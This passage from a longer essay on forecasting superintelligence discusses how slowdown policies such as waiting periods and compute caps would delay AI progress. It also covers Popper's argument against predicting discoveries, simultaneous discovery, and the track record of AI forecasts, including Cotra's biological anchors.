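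The usual argument against slowing down is rivalry with China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, more compute will provide more AI researchers, so the United States might slow down for a while and still move faster than China. This argument depends on export controls holding, and it supports a short slowdown better than a long one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

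### Modelling a fixed delay

The simplest way to put a restriction into a forecast is to add a fixed delay to each step. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, and a rule makes it wait 90 days before starting the next one. Each cycle then takes nine months, and four generations take three years instead of two.

That calculation assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. Amodei's proposal would only stop the company from using its *newest* model for research, so its staff could carry on with the previous one. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w months costs

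delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

With a wait of three months and s = 1.5, the delay is one month, so a generation takes seven months rather than nine. With s = 3, the delay is two months. The delay therefore grows as AI contributes more to research, which suits a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement.

The rule's effect also depends on its details. In the version proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), developers could keep training a model while an earlier snapshot of it went through its waiting period, so even more of the wait would overlap with other work.

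Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations will be enough to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for the overlap and get only 37. Their figures and the others in this table all come from people at the AI Futures Project or from its takeoff model:

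| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
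| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply the rule throughout takeoff. Lifland stresses that these estimates are medians of wide distributions. Because they rely on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The estimate of two to three days is much shorter than the six-week delay, probably because Anthropic postponed one training run but not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving the data and methods, so the run starts later but produces a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial, because six weeks is a lot in a race between companies that are a few months apart, even if it barely changes the date when someone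 first reaches a given capability.

The compute cap has a larger effect because it reduces an input to research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable. Capping that share at 15% would cut the company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If its total compute grows 3.75-fold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending, a rough calculation shows research compute returning to its old level in about 13 months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year.

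The cap is the only measure in the table that would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap with a waiting period, because the cap takes effect immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Modelling a response that grows with capability

To use a fixed delay, a forecaster has to know what the rule will be, and usually nobody does. People are also more likely to intervene as AI becomes more powerful, so the forecaster can instead give each generation of models its own chance of triggering a serious intervention, such as a ban on large training runs.

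Suppose that the chance is 2% for the next generation, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The chance of getting through all five without an intervention is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.47

so an intervention happens in 53% of futures. A constant chance of 13.4% per generation, which is the average of the five, gives nearly the same total of 51%. But with the constant chance, 35% of futures have an intervention within three generations, and with the rising one only 16% do. If the response grows with capability, several quiet years are therefore poor evidence that the rest will be quiet.

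The chance of an intervention also depends on how fast AI advances. Suppose those chances apply to generations that last six months. If AI research accelerates until a generation takes two months, and the chance of an intervention *per month* at each level of capability stays the same, the total chance of an intervention falls from 53% to 22%. Governments have less time to notice, argue and pass a law. They would have years to respond to scaling that needs new factories and power plants, but might have only months to respond to a software explosion inside one company. Society's response therefore makes fast pathways a larger share of the futures in which superintelligence arrives.

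This effect would be smaller if governments could act quickly, and the events of June suggest they sometimes can. But taking a model off the market doesn't stop a company from using it internally, where the software loop would run.

Accidents can trigger intervention too, not just growing capability. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led several countries to abandon nuclear power. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei hurt nobody and did little economic damage. People respond more to vivid events than to measured risk, so a better forecasting model would include a separate chance of an accident in each period and a higher chance of intervention after one. It should also allow for the opposite reaction, because a powerful new AI system might frighten a government into a crash programme to catch up.

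### Modelling separate branches

Some responses are too different to average. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a 24-month pause and a 20% chance to a 6-month pause, which leaves a 55% chance of no pause. The mean delay is

0.25 × 24 + 0.20 × 6 = 7.2 months

The median delay is zero because more than half of the futures have no pause. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in January 2032, it arrives in January 2032, July 2032 or January 2034, depending on the branch. Adding the mean delay gives August 2032, which doesn't match the date in any branch.

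A small chance of a very long delay makes the mean even less informative. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the forecaster moves five percentage points of probability from the 24-month pause to a ten-year one, the mean delay rises from 7.2 months to 12, while the median stays at zero. Someone who reports the mean will then seem to disagree by a year with someone who reports the median, even if they share the same forecast.

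Branches also make a forecast more useful to the people who have to act on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. The probabilities of the branches are still guesses, but readers can replace them with their own without rebuilding the technical model.

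### When the forecast changes the outcome

All three methods leave out reflexivity, because they treat the forecast as something separate from the response.

Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that came true partly because an industry organised itself around it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. From the early 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers used this trend to publish joint roadmaps of the equipment and materials they would need for each coming generation, and when they would need them. A company that made lithography machines, which print the circuits, could invest years ahead because it expected its customers to be ready on time. Chipmakers kept to the schedule because they expected their rivals to keep to it. But the roadmap ended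 in 2016, as physical limits made further shrinking harder and more expensive.

Jedlička uses the economists' term *performativity* for descriptions that help create what they describe. The roadmap affected the pathway as well as the pace, because money and engineers went into shrinking silicon transistors rather than into other kinds of computer. Forecasts based on scaling may be affecting AI in the same way. If investors believe that larger models will be much more capable, they pay for the data centres that make larger models possible, and other methods are tested less.

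A forecast can also defeat itself. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, whose authors wanted to prevent much of what they described. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten points in a published forecast alarm people enough to lower the true chance by three. If p is the published probability, the true one is

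f(p) = 0.6 − 0.3p

If people believe a published forecast of 60%, the chance falls to 42%, which makes the forecast wrong. Publishing 42% instead leaves the true chance at about 47%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 46%, where p = f(p), with f(p) being the true chance after a forecast of p is published. If the main readers are investors, the effect reverses and a high forecast raises the chance.

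Nobody has measured the 0.3 in this example. The value is probably close to zero for most forecasts, because few powerful people read them. It matters more when a government adopts a forecast or a whole industry treats one as its schedule.

### Restrictions that change the pathway

Larsen and Dean observe that a measure can slow AI only by reducing an input, such as compute or labour, or by making developers use their inputs less efficiently. Developers then have a reason to rely more on whatever the measure does not restrict.

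Compute is the clearest case. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the current growth in effective compute, going by Genewein and colleagues' factors. That share would rise to 73% if spending on hardware stopped growing, and to 100% if a ban froze the stock of chips. A company that can't buy more chips gains more from a method that needs half as many, so it will put more of its staff on finding one. Total progress would still be slower, possibly much slower if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms. But new methods would become a more likely route to superintelligence relative to size.

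OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledges that this would miss advances outside pretraining. A company could stay within the limit and still improve its models through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or larger groups of agents. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. They would support such limits only as part of a wider set of rules.

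A ban on training has a different side effect, which annawang calls an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods during the ban but can't use them in a large model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the first training run after a two-year ban gets nine times as much out of the same chips. That run makes up part of the lost time at once, and the jump from the previous model is larger than it would have been without the ban. A forecaster who just delays every date by two years will miss both effects.

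Some safety measures don't change the pathway at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can take extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when any capability arrives. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the best plan that takes compute only from customers cuts it to 51%, within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also slows capabilities research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, but they show why a forecaster can't assume that every strict new rule will delay capabilities.

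An agreement would have to cover several pathways at once, or developers would just switch to one it left out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous kinds of research. Of all the proposals, it would do the most to stop new methods from replacing scale. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because inspectors can't monitor researchers' ideas as easily as they can count chips. If it held for decades, brain emulation and human enhancement would have time to catch up with AI. A forecaster who includes such an agreement as a branch therefore needs separate pathway weights for that branch.

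## Judging how far a future breakthrough can be predicted

A forecaster who gives any weight to new methods has to estimate the chance of a discovery that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no one can rationally predict such discoveries. If he was right without qualification, forecasters could only weigh pathways that need no new ideas, such as building larger models with present methods.

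### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper was attacking *historicism*, his name for theories that claim to predict history from its laws or patterns, as Marx's does. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument that Popper summarised in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
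2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper supports the second step by arguing that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he couldn't know how much later discoveries would raise food production.

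In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example from Popper. A person in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody will invent it in the future.

MacIntyre limits the argument to *radically* new concepts. Anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine them into the idea of a flying machine, so he doesn't count Jules Verne's aircraft as a counterexample. The argument therefore applies to the next important AI method only if that method is a radically new concept rather than a new combination of old ones.

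MacIntyre adds a second argument, from mathematics. He thinks a program that could identify some of the statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a general procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that there isn't one. But Church only ruled out a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* statement. A program that has to identify only some of them could search for short proofs. Once it has found a proof, though, the result is no longer future knowledge, so Popper's argument still applies.

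Popper said his reasons were strictly logical. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the logic is empty, because he defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now. A professor could just as truly tell students that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help forecasters much because, as the article accepts, history contains many discoveries that nobody expected.

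### What the argument leaves open

The wheel example shows that a forecaster can't fully describe an invention in advance. Someone in the Stone Age could still have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. That forecast would have covered the invention's *function*, meaning what it does, but not how it works. Similarly, Mises Wire notes that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

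People can also predict *limits*. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits of information per second, where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon also proved that codes exist that come as close to the limit as anyone likes, but he didn't show how to build practical ones. Engineers first came very close in 1993, with a method called turbo codes. For 45 years they had known how good the invention could be without knowing what it was.

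Predictions of *inputs* can be just as firm. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. It implies that a single-stage rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen has to be nearly nine-tenths fuel to reach orbit. The equation still held for rockets designed half a century later.

The last kind is *rates*. The price of computation has fallen steadily for six decades, through several changes of technology that nobody could have described at the start. Popper would have called this a trend rather than a law (see "Immutable Laws and Contingent Trends" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so a forecaster who extends one should be able to name those conditions.

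Popper and MacIntyre both accepted that some predictions are possible. McDonough notes that Popper exempted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under given conditions. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of MacIntyre's book, lists things he considered predictable, including statistical regularities and the events people put in their schedules.

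Superintelligence is easier to predict than the wheel in one respect, because it is defined by what a system can do. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require it to beat tens of thousands of experts but don't specify how it is built. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting superintelligence itself, but it does apply to forecasting the pathway, mainly where that involves paradigm shifts.

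### When several people make the same discovery

Two people have made the same discovery at about the same time more often than we would expect if discoveries depended only on individual genius. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that inventions come when a culture has the necessary parts, more or less regardless of who puts them together.

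By the 1930s, someone could reasonably have expected an answer soon to the question Alan Turing settled in 1936, without knowing what the answer would be. MacIntyre uses Turing's proof, on which much of computing depends, as an example of something nobody could have rationally predicted. But David Hilbert had made the question famous in the 1920s, and by the 1930s logicians had the tools to answer it. Church reached an equivalent result by a different method a few months before Turing.

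Simultaneous discovery doesn't show that every discovery is inevitable, though. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples go to one person each and 264 attract several people at once. The other 368 are left on the tree. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases of simultaneous discovery, and the numbers match the model well except at the top:

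| Number of discoverers | Apples in Price's model | Cases studied by Merton and Barber |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

So simultaneous discoveries can be common even if people miss more than a third of what they could have found. Three times as many people would miss only about 50 apples. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that someone will find a method if its ingredients already exist and many people are looking for it. AI research meets the second condition better than almost any field in history, especially now that AI systems do some of the searching.

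Near-simultaneous releases by AI companies are weaker evidence than the case of Church and Turing, because the companies watch one another. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025. By then OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning could produce long and useful reasoning, so DeepSeek knew the approach could work, though it still had to work out how.

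### What experts expected to work

The best record of expectations about mechanisms comes from the survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked:

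| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms drawn from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with bodies | 34.9% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| An unlisted method that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
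| Logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarms | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Today's leading systems are neural networks that developers train on large datasets with fast hardware. In the survey, these three approaches came fourth, fifth and sixth, each chosen by under 40% of respondents, even though AlexNet had combined all three in the autumn of 2012, shortly before the survey began. The top three choices, which all involve understanding or imitating the mind, have contributed much less to today's systems.

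The respondents predicted each ingredient better than the combination. If they had chosen each one independently, only about 5% would have picked all three (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355). The true share could be higher, since people who like neural networks may also like data, but it can't exceed 35.5%. Combinations are hard to predict because there are so many. The 14 specific approaches on the list can form 364 groups of three.

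The survey also left out reinforcement learning and learning to predict text, two of the main ways developers train current models. Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and included it partly to make people think about what would be involved before giving a date. This seems to have had little effect on the dates, because the survey found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and when they expected success. If people's views on the approach had shaped their dates, those who chose brain emulation should have given different dates from those who chose faster hardware.

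*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, drawn from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. It adds that the 72 who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. According to the results page published by PT-AI, one of the conferences surveyed, 107 respondents were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers. The bias matters less for respondents' choice of approaches than for their predicted dates, because the groups' choices didn't differ significantly except on brain emulation.

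About 30 survey respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two answered "never" when asked for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of success, so some must have interpreted the first question loosely. Nobody can fully score the survey yet, because a method that the respondents called "completely unknown" might still supply the last step.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and this used far more energy than it released, since nuclei repel protons and most of the protons missed.

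Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech the next day. The claim that something was impossible annoyed him, and within weeks he had thought of a way to do it. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 doublings, there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

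Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there no longer seemed any reason to maintain it. That week Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported evidence that neutrons split uranium. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction.

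People often cite Rutherford's speech to show that experts can't predict breakthroughs. He was right about the mechanism he had in mind, since nobody ever got useful power by firing protons at atoms that way. But he wrongly concluded that because this mechanism would fail, all others would too. Some critics make the same inference when they argue that human-level AI is far off because predicting text can't lead to it.

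Szilard predicted much more than a Popperian might expect. He knew he needed an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, what would follow if one existed, and which experiment would find it. But he couldn't say whether such an element existed. Until fission was discovered, a sensible forecaster would have given his idea a modest probability, though nobody could have calculated the figure.

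### Before language models and before reasoning models

In 2006 some of the field's founders attended a conference at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years of AI research. Müller and Bostrom report some of the participants' electronic votes. Of 123 people, 50 thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would never happen. Participants also voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 5 of 89 thought people already did, and about half chose a hundred years or more, or never. The wording implies that simulating thought requires understanding the brain first. Language models have since reproduced much of what people do by thinking, although their developers still don't understand how the brain does it.

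Forecasts just before the rise of large language models were no better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from 2019, the year before OpenAI released GPT-3. Researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, even though the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

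Daniel Kokotajlo did much better in *What 2026 looks like*, an August 2021 essay whose predictions he reviews in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected companies to keep training larger language models, to add images and other data, and to link many calls to a model into what he called "bureaucracies", much like today's groups of agents. GPT-3 was already a year old, so he could ask what people would build with an existing method, without needing a radically new concept.

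Reasoning models are an even clearer test of MacIntyre's distinction. They combine three things researchers already had by 2022: language models, written step-by-step reasoning, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In his terms, they were predictable, but most forecasters still missed them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

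Forecasts in an earlier contest failed for a similar reason. In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the following June. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the forecasts, reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the score was 50%. Google had trained a language model further on scientific papers, had it write out its working, and taken the most common of many answers. Together, these simple ideas made a forecast based on the previous trend useless within a year.

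The conceptual barrier that Popper and MacIntyre described therefore explains few of the forecasting failures in AI so far. Forecasters mostly did not foresee which combination of known ideas would work, or how well.

### Is the date or the rate easier to predict?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. If people always answer "about twenty years", the date they predict depends on when they are asked rather than on how close AI is.

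Later surveys have used larger samples, but their forecast dates still shift by more than the time between surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys conducted a year apart, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. New evidence can justify a large revision, but a 13-year shift in one year shows that the original forecast was much more uncertain than its median date suggested.

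Rates have a better record. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond collected the historical costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels, chemicals and computer hardware. They pretended to stand at each past date, extended the trend from the data available then, and compared the result with what happened. The errors followed a common pattern. In a simplified form, the standard error of a forecast is

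error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data, and K is the typical size of a year's surprise. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so the last step is to convert it into a factor.

The two terms under the root have different causes. Each future year brings a new surprise, and τ independent surprises have a total variance of K²τ. The forecaster also estimates the trend from only m years of data, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same estimation error in each of the τ years, which adds K²τ²/m.

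Suppose K is 0.2, which means costs typically end a year about 20% above or below the trend. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the sum is 10 + 100/10 = 20, its square root is 4.47, and the error is 0.2 × 4.47 = 0.89. Since e^0.89 is about 2.4, one standard error is a factor of 2.4 in either direction, and two standard errors are a factor of about six.

| Years ahead | Factor with 10 years of data | Factor with 60 years of data |
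|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

A longer record helps most with distant forecasts, because it only reduces the error in the trend.

The faster a technology improves, the less a factor of 2.4 changes the predicted date. If costs fall by 10% a year, it takes about eight and a half years to make up the difference. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, it takes a little over two years, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes less than five months. Fast trends are therefore unusually good for predicting when a given *input* will be available, as long as they continue.

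That last condition is a serious one, because the formula assumes that the future resembles the past apart from random surprises and that the forecaster can measure the past correctly. For AI software, the disagreement about past gains changes a ten-year forecast by a factor of about a thousand, far more than the 2.4. The full version of the formula also lets one year's surprise carry over to the next, which widens the errors. The 53 technologies are also ones that kept improving, since the pair had set aside others with no clear trend.

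Choosing a different curve doesn't solve the problem. An S-curve, for example, needs a ceiling, and early data contain very little information about where it is. The physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth follows an S-shape, fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he called the estimate notional. Fisher and Severini report that the figure in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

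Genewein and colleagues likewise consider growth in compute relatively easy to forecast, but not the abilities it will bring. They add that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty increases so quickly that a mean or median forecast may not help with decisions.

### How recent AI forecasts have scored

Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores have been fairly accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

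Other forecasts missed by much more in the same direction. The best score on the MATH problems was nearly four times the 13% that forecasters had expected ten months earlier. AI experts had given the Olympiad gold medal an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

These forecasts don't establish that forecasters should add a correction for excessive caution, because they all cover the years from 2021 to 2025, when progress was fast. Someone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period and poorly in a slow one, and optimists were badly wrong in the 1960s. Forecasts of different benchmarks are also related, because one new training method can raise many scores at once, so twenty forecasts that were all too low may amount to only two or three independent failures.

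Forecasts are even harder to score when there are few of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes two tasks in each of five areas, including mathematics, video and game design. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. This is good practice because it commits the forecaster to a range. But suppose AI manages at least four of the five easier tasks. This would happen 74% of the time if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, and 19% of the time if the forecaster's "80%" events happened only half the time. The result favours perfect calibration over the alternative by only about four to one, even if the five areas are independent.

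No one can yet score forecasts of the pathway to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and this gap is wider for superintelligence. They do think that trends in compute, large investments, and scaling laws are informative, though all three concern inputs or rates.

### Anchoring a forecast on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) tried to forecast transformative AI without knowing the mechanism that would produce it. It drew on the human brain, the only existing general intelligence, and on the process that produced it, to make several rough estimates, or *anchors*, of how much computation it might take to train a transformative model.

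The simplest is the *lifetime anchor*. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other end, the *evolution anchor* counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. A *genome anchor*, based on the amount of information in human DNA, and three *neural network anchors* fall between these two. The neural network anchors assume a model about as powerful as a brain and estimate the computation needed to train it from how the training needs of existing networks grow with size. They differ in how long the model has to act before it receives feedback on how well it did.

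Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 65% to the three neural network anchors together, and 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors. She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount of computation, which gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacks this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argues that how much computation a task needs depends on the method. The brain shows how much evolution's method needed, but engineers will use a different method, and nobody will know how much computation it needs until they have it. He parodies the approach by reasoning that, because a brain runs on about 20 watts, AGI should have arrived when computers could draw 20 watts.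 As a precedent, he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with brains in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

This is Popper's argument in engineering terms. The number that the forecast needs is a property of an invention that nobody has made.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant more to bound the date than to pinpoint it. If evolution produced general intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, people with that much computation could in principle repeat the search, so they probably wouldn't need much more. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against this argument, because an upper limit doesn't depend on which method engineers find. But the limit is very loose, because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. Even if available computation grew tenfold a year, it would take 17 years to get from the lowest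 anchor to the highest.

A second reply is that Yudkowsky's approach gives forecasters very little to use instead. He thought AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median but declined to give a distribution of dates, so nobody can compare their forecasts in detail. When a rough model states its inputs, others can find and replace any that are wrong.

Cotra's forecast was too late largely because of one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that they cut it at least threefold every year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years gives a 16-fold saving, while a threefold cut every year gives a saving of about 59,000-fold.

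Yudkowsky was right that new methods would change how much computation a given ability takes, and they changed it far more than the model allowed. But the change came mostly from steady, small improvements, which researchers could measure and include in the next version of the model. He was much less right that forecasters could learn nothing from the approach. The low end of the range has also been tested. In 2022 Google trained a language model called PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the lifetime anchor's basic figure. PaLM was well short of human-level AI. Cotra had given that anchor little weight because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.

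### Claims about a mechanism that a forecaster can defend

Szilard's patent is a better model for a forecaster than either Vinge's indifference to the mechanism or a detailed story of how superintelligence will be built. In it, Szilard claimed that a certain process would follow if a part with a certain function existed, and he described how to look for that part. The corresponding claim about recursive self-improvement is that if AI can do all of AI research, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one come sooner, then progress will accelerate until it reaches some limit. A forecaster can make this claim without knowing what the AI researchers will discover. The two conditions can also be assessed separately, using measurements of automation as evidence for the first and measurements of returns to research for the second.

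Claims about new methods are defensible when they describe what the method will do and point to ingredients that already exist. Suppose a forecaster says that within five years developers will probably have models that keep learning after release. This is defensible because many groups are working on it, prototypes exist, and everyone can recognise success without agreeing on the design. The claim that developers will do it with one particular architecture needs much stronger evidence and should get a lower probability, because that architecture is only one of many ways to make the first claim true. The 2012 survey suggests that a combination of three particular methods should get a lower probability still.

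Forecasters can at most estimate how often radically new concepts appear. Physicists can't say what the next important idea in physics will be, but they can count how often such ideas have come in the past. In AI, one might count perhaps two or three changes as large as the transformer in fifteen years. At two per fifteen years, the chance of at least one more within five years is 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49%, and at three it is 63%. The count depends on what qualifies, and more researchers or more capable AI could raise the rate. The rate is also no evidence that the next such change would lead to superintelligence. That claim needs an argument about what present methods lack.

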